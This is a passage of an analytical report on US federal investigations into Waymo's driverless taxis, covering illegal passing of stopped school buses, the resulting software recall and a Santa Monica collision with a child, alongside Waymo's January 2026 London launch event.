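# Waymo's US safety investigations and its January 2026 London announcement

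## Waymo, its US regulators and the events of January 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a taxi service in several American cities with no one in the driver's seat. On the evening of 28 January 2026, it held an event at the London Transport Museum to present its plan to open the same service in London later that year. On the same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The date of the London event comes from *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026), a report by Road Safety GB, a British road safety body whose director was in the audience. The date of the investigation comes from NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

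Nothing suggests that Waymo and NHTSA timed their actions around each other. NHTSA acted on the day Waymo filed the crash report that federal rules required. But when Waymo was citing its US safety record to Londoners, US agencies were still examining parts of that record, and had been since before the Santa Monica case.

### How the service works

A Waymo taxi is an ordinary car fitted with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set places and conditions. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver. The cars in the American investigations were electric Jaguar I-PACEs running the fifth-generation Waymo Driver.

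The system uses several kinds of sensor to detect what is around the car. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the reflected light to produce a three-dimensional view by day or night. Waymo fits 29 cameras to each Jaguar to pick out features such as traffic lights and construction zones from hundreds of metres away. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The car also has microphones, as Road Safety GB noted, and a computer in the boot that uses the sensor data to control steering and braking in real time.

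The car also carries a detailed map. According to Waymo (2020), staff map a new area by manually driving sensor-equipped cars down each street. The company then turns the lidar data into a map with lane lines, speed limits and traffic signals, and tests it before sharing it with the fleet. Because the map already shows permanent features, the system can use its sensors mainly for what changes, such as other vehicles and pedestrians. London was at the first stage of this mapping process in January 2026. People were driving about 24 Waymo cars on its streets, according to a Sky News report carried by a local radio station, Coast FM (*Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'*, 2026).

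Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, described what this means in its preliminary account of the Santa Monica crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without human intervention and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, but it operates this way only inside a geofenced area (one with boundaries drawn on a map) or under particular conditions. Passengers hail the car through an app and can travel only within that area, which in Miami was 60 square miles when service began. Every driverless mile in Waymo's record therefore comes from a zone that the company had chosen and mapped.

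"Driverless" here means that no one is in the driver's seat, so a car that drives itself in testing with a safety driver, who can take over, is not driverless. Driverless cars get human help through remote assistance, in which an agent elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. After the Santa Monica collision, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. A car can also send an agent a question when its software cannot interpret a scene with confidence. A wrong answer can lead the car to make a wrong move, as happened beside a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January.

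Waymo's cars had covered 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of December 2025, according to a total the company published in March 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Waymo*). The figures circulating in January were lower. Waymo cited 127 million miles when it opened in Miami, and Road Safety GB's report of the London event gave "over one hundred million". Waymo wrote in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it had passed a million rides a month that spring. By 11 December, when CleanTechnica (2025) reprinted the post, the year's total was over 14 million rides, more than triple the number for 2024. The fleet was small, with about 2,500 vehicles in November 2025, according to TTNews' *Waymo Launches Miami Robotaxi Service, Testing at Airport*. Sky News put around 1,000 in San Francisco and the Bay Area and 700 in Los Angeles.

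### What NHTSA can do

NHTSA has legal power over vehicle manufacturers in matters of safety defects. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, these include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" that poses an unreasonable risk. The word "performance" matters for a company like Waymo because it is broad enough to cover a car whose parts all work but whose software drives it past a stopped school bus.

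*Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes NHTSA's procedure. Staff gather complaints, manufacturers' reports and news stories, and consider how severe a possible failure would be and how often it seems to happen. If they find enough evidence of a possible defect, they open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of an investigation. This is not a finding of fault, and it can follow a single incident. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that NHTSA opened one after a media report of one such incident. The agency reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. The Santa Monica evaluation also began with one crash.

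Investigators then send the manufacturer a list of questions. Waymo received one about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December 2025. NHTSA wanted further details by 20 January, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If the answers leave too much unresolved, NHTSA can move to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and requests information from competing manufacturers. If the evidence shows a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, the agency can ask for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can make a formal decision and order one. If the manufacturer still refuses, the Department of Justice can take it to court.

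It seldom goes that far, because manufacturers usually file their own recall during the investigation. Most recalls involve no formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations.

A recall starts when the manufacturer files a defect report, known as a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. For an ordinary car, the hard part is getting the repair done, because the manufacturer has to write to the owners and some never bring the car in. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no other owners to notify and could update the cars itself. It reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, that all 3,067 affected vehicles had received the new software between 5 and 17 November. The repair was therefore complete more than three weeks before the recall formally began. A software recall is usually a formal admission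 of a defect that an update can fix without taking cars off the road.

Waymo called its recall voluntary, which is accurate in that NHTSA had not ordered it. But the agency's evaluation had been open for nearly eight weeks by then, and federal law requires any manufacturer that identifies a safety defect to report and remedy it.

The last step is the recall query, in which NHTSA investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate. An ordinary recall can fall short because too few cars receive the remedy, even if the remedy works. Waymo had updated every car, so the remaining question was whether the new software worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaced the school bus evaluation with it, as the website Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A Reuters story three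 days later, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), also says NHTSA acted because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

NHTSA aims to complete a preliminary evaluation within eight months, a recall query within eight and an engineering analysis within 18, according to *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The school bus evaluation took more than 12 months. If the agency meets its target for the recall query, it will finish the query in July 2027.

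### What the NTSB can do

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident or dangerous incident and makes recommendations, which may go to the company, a regulator or anyone else concerned. It cannot order a recall or penalise anyone. It also brings those involved into the investigation as parties, who include Waymo and the Austin school district in the school bus case, and Waymo and the city's police department in the Santa Monica case.

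The influence of such recommendations is debatable. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* describes them as "typically adopted" by airlines and manufacturers. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, is less hopeful about those on automated vehicles. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that many get no satisfactory reply, including from NHTSA. He lists six, going back to 2015, on which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. He still thinks the investigation is worth having, because other companies can learn from published findings that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

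Koopman expected the NTSB to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report in 12 to 24 months. The NTSB published preliminary reports on both Waymo cases on 3 March 2026. By his estimate, the final school bus report will come between January 2027 and January 2028, too late to inform a decision on whether Waymo should carry passengers in London in 2026.

### Timeline

The dates below come from the agencies' notices, Waymo's announcements and press reports from the time. Waymo's London plan and the US inquiries had made news within days of each other once before. Waymo first announced that it would bring its taxis to London, and two days later NHTSA opened the school bus evaluation.

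| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Waymo announces that it intends to offer driverless rides in London in 2026 |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation of Waymo cars and school buses (PE25013) |
| 5 December 2025 | Waymo says that it will file a software recall |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall; NHTSA makes it public the next day |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
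| 14 January 2026 | Another passes a school bus in Austin, this one on a special-needs route |
| 22 January 2026 | Waymo opens its Miami service to the public |
| 23 January 2026 | A Waymo car strikes a child in Santa Monica; Waymo tells NHTSA the same day |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB announces its school bus investigation |
| 28 January 2026 | Waymo holds its London event |
| 28 January 2026 | NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation of the Santa Monica collision (PE26001) |
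| 29 January 2026 | The Santa Monica evaluation becomes public |
| 3 March 2026 | The NTSB publishes preliminary accounts of the 12 January Austin incident and the Santa Monica collision |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens its recall query on the school bus repair (RQ26006) |

### Which investigations were public on 28 January

In early 2026, a phrase such as "the US investigation into Waymo" could refer to any of several inquiries. NHTSA and the NTSB were separately investigating the school bus cases, with different powers. NHTSA was also investigating the Santa Monica collision, and by the time of its March account, the NTSB was too. In the school bus cases, Waymo's cars had repeatedly broken traffic law but no one was hurt, and Waymo had already conceded a defect. The Santa Monica case was a single crash with minor injuries, in which Waymo conceded nothing and argued that its car had done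 better than a human driver would have.

When Waymo's staff spoke in London, both school bus inquiries were public. NHTSA's had been open for more than three months and had led to a recall, and the NTSB had announced its own five days earlier. The Santa Monica evaluation was not yet public. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) appeared on Thursday, the day after the London event. Waymo published its own account of the collision, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), "late Wednesday", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). London is five hours ahead of Washington and eight ahead of California, so the post very probably went up after the museum event had ended.

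Waymo had known about the collision since the day it happened. It also wrote in the post that NHTSA had told it an investigation was coming. The published dates do not show whether NHTSA told Waymo this before the London event began, or whether the people on stage knew. A reporter filing from the museum that night could have written about the two federal inquiries involving school buses, but would have needed a source inside Waymo or NHTSA to write about the third inquiry.

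## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, the driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop arm, a small stop sign that folds out from the left side of the bus. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front to keep children from walking where the driver cannot see them.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that all 50 states and the District of Columbia require cars coming from either direction to stop for a stopped school bus displaying its signals on a two-lane road with no median. State laws vary for four-lane roads and roads with a median. The rule is the same whether a person or a computer is driving. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) notes that in Texas,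 where most of the known Waymo incidents happened, it is an offence to fail "to stop or remain stopped" while the bus displays its signals.

Many of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on too soon. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver may go after stopping and checking that the way is clear. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all before reaching it. He told this to Ekbatani (2026) for *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

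### The Atlanta manoeuvre

The federal case began with a phone video from Atlanta, Georgia. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, which had its red lights flashing and its crossing control arm and stop arm out. According to NHTSA's opening notice, the car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front of it, and turned left again to drive down the bus's left side. It passed the crossing control arm, close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

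Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. Its reply appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, an investigation by the Austin television station KXAN. The lack of a visible signal could explain why the car set off, since the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It is a poorer explanation for why the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove past the arm.

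NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. At the time, it had no crash or injury on record and estimated that the evaluation covered 2,000 vehicles.

### What the Austin cameras recorded

The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District to review its own footage. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. But all 519 of the district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the district uses the recordings to issue citations.

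These cameras made Austin the best-documented city, but Waymo's cars did not necessarily behave worst there. In Atlanta, as Koopman points out, a report depended on someone witnessing the violation. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, but that is weak evidence that none occurred unless its buses carry similar cameras.

By 29 October 2025 the Austin cameras had caught Waymo cars passing stopped school buses 12 times. That day the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a second letter sent on 20 November, put the total at 19, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Five of the 19 had happened after Waymo's reply.

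The district singled out one of those five, on 14 November, when a Waymo car on South First Street stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated away before the student was out of the road. Waymo told KXAN that its cars in the Austin incidents had proceeded cautiously when no one was in their path. That may be literally true here, since the student had already cleared the car's lane. But a child who is still in the road can turn back, which is a good reason to require drivers to wait until the bus has finished loading. KXAN could see children in six of the videos it reviewed.

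### The request to suspend service

In the same letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer that day. Waymo asked for a meeting and kept its cars running. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "respectfully declined to stop operating". Atlanta's school district has made a similar request, according to Blad.

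Within days, on 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, emailed Waymo about the district's letter (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether Waymo had stopped running at those times or planned to, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days after the email.

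Waymo did not tell Reuters why it had refused the suspension, according to a copy of the story in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. Its other statements suggest that it thought the problem was solved. It told KXAN that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, Axios reported. By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the repair, the district had issued a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

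The district had little leverage beyond issuing $300 tickets and threatening to sue. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that NHTSA regulates vehicles, while state legislatures regulate how a "driver" behaves in traffic. Koopman could find no sign that Texas had penalised the company. He argues that a human who had broken this law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a points system that would force a fleet off the road after repeated dangerous driving.

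No human drives as many miles as a fleet, so a raw count of offences will make any large fleet look bad. I don't think this objection answers Koopman's other complaint, though.

 

Instead of suspending service, Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during bus hours, or used bus positions published by tracking apps to route its cars around the buses. Koopman knew of no evidence that it did either. Suspending service was also possible. Waymo briefly halted its San Francisco service just before Christmas, after a power cut left its cars standing in the road, as reported in School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

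### Why a stopped car set off again

Waymo described the fault to NHTSA in recall report 25E084. Its software includes features that keep a car from holding up what Waymo calls priority vehicles, among them public buses and school buses. Normally this is useful, because a taxi that is blocking a bus ought to move. Beside a school bus with its lights flashing, it ought to stay where it is. The failure went as follows:

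1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus, as it should.
2. While it was yielding, the software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. From those predictions, it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It gave clearing the way precedence over staying still, and the car drove on with the bus's signals still active.

The priority-vehicle features predated the failure, which appeared only with the driverless software release of 20 August 2025. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being in the way, and the priority-vehicle features moved it. The recall covered every driverless release from 20 August up to, but not including, that of 5 November, and applied to 3,067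 vehicles.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but Waymo gave no location and NHTSA said the Atlanta car stopped before driving on, so these may be two separate events. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo did not describe the update's other changes to how its cars behave around school buses.

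Waymo wrote to the district on the day it began installing the fix, and the last of the 19 incidents came on 14 November, three days before it finished. The five incidents after the letter therefore show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but they do not show that the completed repair failed, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. The 1 December citation is the first in the Austin count after the repair.

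Waymo added that there were no collisions and that the sensors and software for detecting people worked normally throughout. So the fault was in the software that controls when the car goes, and the car could presumably still have braked for a child in its path. But Waymo conceded that driving past the bus might carry a higher risk of collision than remaining stopped.

The recalled fault probably does not account for every incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. The Austin violations also began in the first week of school, in August, before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Some of the cars in KXAN's videos drove past the bus's first stop arm and then braked sharply alongside it. They seem to have recognised the signals too late, whereas the recalled fault made cars set off too early.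 Even a fully effective repair for that fault could leave these other cases unsolved, unless Waymo's changes, which it has not described, also dealt with them.

Koopman had asked whether the problem was old or new, and thought either answer would be awkward for Waymo. If it was old, the company had missed it or left it alone until the public complained. If it was new, the cars had built up their earlier safe mileage on different software, and Waymo could not have relied on that mileage to predict how the new version would behave around school buses. According to Waymo, the recalled fault was new, but the August incidents suggest that at least part of the problem was older.

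### The remote agent's answer on 12 January

The best-documented incident came two months after the repair and had a different immediate cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes each way, a turning lane and no median. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

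According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming toward the school bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

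The agent's answer was clearly wrong, and the car had stayed stopped until it received that answer. In the recalled fault, by contrast, the software started the car moving without human input. Going only by the NTSB's account, the repaired software may have worked as Waymo designed it to.

Human error only partly explains this. The software could not determine on its own whether a school bus in clear daylight had its signals on, and Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. The question also combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant that either was false. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see on screen or how the agent reached that answer. Better training might make such mistakes rarer, and a rule that keeps the car stopped while its own sensors detect an extended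 stop arm would guard against the rest.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has a misleading headline, because the NTSB called its information preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. It is still investigating the incident, as case HWY26FH007, along with the others in Austin.

On 3 December, 40 days before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent used to decide that a car could proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the interface its agents use.

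### The count after the repair

In early December, after the 20th citation, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a car park and school buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. In one, on 19 December, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

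News reports give several totals for Austin, mostly because they date from different days.

| Date of count | Waymo violations in Austin since August 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | NewsNation |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | CBS News |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Ekbatani |
| 29 January 2026 (date of report) | 23 | Blad |

The last two figures conflict, and the lower one may be an older count. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases in early December 2025, and by 29 January 2026 they had recorded nine since May 2025.

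The Austin figures suggest that the repair helped. The district recorded 1.5 violations a week before the repair. From 17 November to mid-January it recorded about five in just over eight weeks, or 0.6 a week. Excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, the rate was closer to one a week. The drop fits Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement", although five incidents are too few for a firm estimate. The improvement falls well short of the guarantee the district had asked for.

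In another violation on 25 March 2026, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding. The NTSB added the incident to its existing investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo replied that it cared deeply about road safety and would keep working with the school district and the NTSB. Talk1370 also reported that the NTSB was reviewing a case in which Waymo vehicles drove past lowered barriers at an Austin railway crossing.

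### The recall query

Recall query RQ26006 replaced PE25013 on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles. That is nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the incidents that came after it.

In its opening document, NHTSA referred to "a large number of reported incidents" and said that most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny read the document and found that NHTSA had marked the totals as confidential. The only visible figure was eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why this was so far below the 19 in press reports. The eight may be citations from after the repair. The district issued five or so of those by mid-January and one in March, which makes at least six, and it may have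 issued others in between.

The count of 19 violations in Austin was nearly a year old by then. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also gave 19 for Austin. That count stops at 14 November 2025, so it leaves out every Austin incident after the repair, the subject of the new query.

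"A majority" also doesn't show whether the repair reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the repair when NHTSA opened the query. Even if the repair had cut the rate sharply, most of the incidents could still have happened in the longer period. The statement does establish that violations after the repair were far from isolated. Calculating any change in the rate would require the totals that NHTSA is withholding and the distance Waymo's cars drove in each period.

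Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If so, this is a real change from the previous autumn, when Austin alone was issuing more than one a week. But those seven months or so include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording the offence, so the claim is most convincing for Austin, where every bus has cameras, and less so for cities that rely on witnesses. NHTSA had announced no result from the query by early December 2026.

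### Whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers

Waymo has maintained throughout that its cars handle school buses better than people do. On 23 January 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement reported by Blad that the cars safely navigated "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", that none of the Austin events had involved a collision, and that he was confident their performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

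Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, about 42 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey-based estimate from the national association of state school transport directors. In Austin, Hafezizadeh estimated a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district introduced its current camera system. On East Oltorf Street, four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped.

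Testing Peña's claim would require data on how often Waymo cars and human drivers encounter stopped school buses and how often they pass them. Peña gave no violation rate, and "thousands" of encounters is too vague to calculate one. When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo cited a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure doesn't measure how often its cars break the school bus law.

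The Austin cameras allow a rough comparison between Waymo and other drivers because they record everyone. NewsNation reported that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, at a time when 19 of the violations, or about one in 350, were Waymo's. Before the repair, then, Waymo's cars were doing better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that Austin's school buses met. Hafezizadeh's annual figure of 7,000 violations, which is hard to reconcile with 6,700 citations in a few months, works out to roughly 195 a week over a school year of about 36 weeks. Waymo had 1.5 a week, so by that figure its cars would have to make up more than one in 130 of the vehicles.

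Waymo has not published its share of Austin's traffic. It had about 2,500 cars in November 2025, with some 1,700 in California, leaving around 800 for Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Austin, a city of nearly a million people, probably had a few hundred. Taxis are on the road for much more of the day than private cars, so Waymo's could conceivably make up one vehicle in 350 on the streets it serves, though one in 130 seems unlikely. After the repair, at about one violation per school week, the two thresholds fall to around one in 500 and one in 200, so Waymo's cars might have been about as good as the average driver, or somewhat better or worse.

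Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers, but he did not show how he calculated this. On the pre-repair figures above, he would be right if Waymo's cars made up about one in 3,500 of the vehicles that the buses met, or one in 1,300 on the annual figure. The published data are too limited to rule that out, and they also do not support Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers.

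Even if Waymo's cars were safer on average, that would not settle whether the company should have suspended service during school hours. A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations would be worth accepting if they prevent many more deaths and injuries overall. That is a reasonable defence of having the cars on the road at all, but the district asked only for a temporary halt during the hours when a known fault could put children at risk. Waymo could have agreed and still run its cars for the other 16 hours of the day.

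NHTSA may be able to replace these estimates with a proper rate. In December 2025 it asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, the number missing from every public version of the comparison.

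## The collision with a child in Santa Monica

Unlike the school bus cases, the Santa Monica case involves a collision, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl. No agency has found that the car broke any law. Waymo argues that its car reacted faster than a person could have. NHTSA wants to know whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before it had anything to react to.

### What happened on 24th Street

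The best public account is the NTSB's preliminary one. The agency had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. The car, now empty, turned left and headed north on 24th Street. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at the stop sign where 24th Street meets Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved toward the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the one ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban, a large SUV, stood between the car and the girl until she came out. The car was traveling at 17 mph.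 It braked and hit her near its front-right headlight.

The child fell, then walked to the far kerb. The car stopped almost immediately in its own lane. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. In a statement carried by the Michigan radio station WHMI, the police had first described "a low speed, non-injury collision" and said that she had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

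The first reports were slightly different. In its opening notice, NHTSA wrote that the child ran "from behind a double parked SUV", and news outlets repeated this. Waymo's crash report, in a copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), instead mentions "vehicles stopped in the opposing lane of travel". The NTSB later clarified that the Suburban was waiting in a line of traffic, as the local news site Santa Monica Lookout noted.

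A double-parked SUV sounds like an obstacle left where it should not have been, whereas a queue forms at a stop sign beside a school most mornings at drop-off time, and children do get out of waiting cars. A queue therefore makes the girl's appearance easier to foresee. Her appearance was still not likely at any particular gap, and drivers often pass lines of stationary traffic without slowing to walking pace. But NHTSA also listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the NTSB's account does not contradict this.

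The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and the car was well under that limit when it hit the child. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which is 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph, and the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. The car could have obeyed both limits, because even allowing for its braking distance, it had nearly 30 feet to accelerate gently from 15 to 17 mph. It could also have been doing 17 mph already in the 15 mph zone. Waymo should be able to settle this from its logs.

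### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo said in its post of 28 January that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to "our peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If that is right, the difference in speed mattered a great deal for the girl's safety, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. At 14 mph, a car carries about 5.4 times as much energy as at 6 mph (14² ÷ 6² = 196 ÷ 36).

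The impact speed of under 6 mph is a measurement, though it comes from Waymo. The NTSB has published the 17 mph figure but no speed at impact. The minor injuries and the almost immediate stop fit a slow impact. The impact speed of 14 mph, by contrast, comes from a simulation, and Waymo's post doesn't show how it was calculated.

Waymo did not name the model in the text of the post either. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the words "peer-reviewed model" link to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), which introduces a model called NIEON. NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", simulates a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the danger. Waymo uses it as a standard for its own software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues,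 2022), the software must do at least as well as NIEON across groups of test scenarios in which another road user does something surprising.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a paper by four Waymo employees including Scanlon and Kusano, gives the technical details. The model first estimates when the driver would respond. It treats a response as the result of surprise. For example, a driver expects the road ahead to stay clear, sees evidence that someone is running into it, and acts once enough evidence has built up. The model therefore predicts faster responses to sudden events than to gradual ones. People at Waymo follow set rules to mark when the surprising evidence starts and ends, and a statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving converts those times into a single response time.

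The model then simulates the driver's response. Braking increases at a fixed rate to 8.3 metres per second squared, a hard stop, which the researchers took from human crashes and near-crashes. They also simulate swerving left or right while braking. Kusano and colleagues say Waymo then picks whichever of the three responses has the best outcome, an advantage real drivers don't have.

NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it never glances at a phone, and according to both papers, no human driver is so consistently attentive. In the main test, Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found 16 conflicts in which the simulated Waymo car needed urgent evasive action. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the serious injury risk by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

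The peer review of this work does not extend to the figure for Santa Monica, which Waymo calculated in the five days after the collision. Waymo was already calling the work peer-reviewed in 2022, and SAE International published the paper by Scanlon and colleagues (2026) in April 2026, more than two months after the crash. Reviewers of that paper would have looked at a method and at 16 conflicts in Arizona.

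NIEON's most important assumption is that the human driver travels at the same speed as the car it is being compared with, because the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of that car. If Waymo applied the model as published, the attentive human in its comparison also passed the queue at 17 mph, the Waymo car's speed. The model was not designed to predict whether a human would have chosen that speed.

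Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish *collision avoidance*, the urgent braking or steering once a conflict has begun, from *conflict avoidance*, what a driver does beforehand to prevent one. Their examples of conflict avoidance include obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions", meaning driving with regard to what might be hidden from view. A tall SUV in a school queue is an occlusion. NIEON tests only collision avoidance, and Waymo's post did not mention this restriction.

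### How much the approach speed mattered

The arithmetic below shows how much the assumption matters. The numbers are only illustrative, because the NTSB has not published the car's deceleration or the distance at which the girl came into view.

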